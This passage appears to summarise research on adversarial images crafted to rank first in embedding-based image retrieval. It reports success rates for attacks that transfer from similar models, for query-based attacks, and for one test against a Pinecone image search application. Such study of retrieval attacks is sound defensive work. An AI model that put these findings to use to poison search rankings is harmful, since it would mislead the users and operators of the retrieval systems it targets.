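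The attacks were less reliable when the attacker did not know the embedding model. Images made for other models ranked first for about 76% of captions if one of those models closely resembled the target, and for 0.2% or less otherwise. Without a similar model, an attacker who sent 100,000 queries to the target could get an image ranked first for at most 5% of captions. Images made for a public model ranked first for 7.5% of queries, and in the top five for 31.7%, in an image search application from Pinecone, which sells vector databases.
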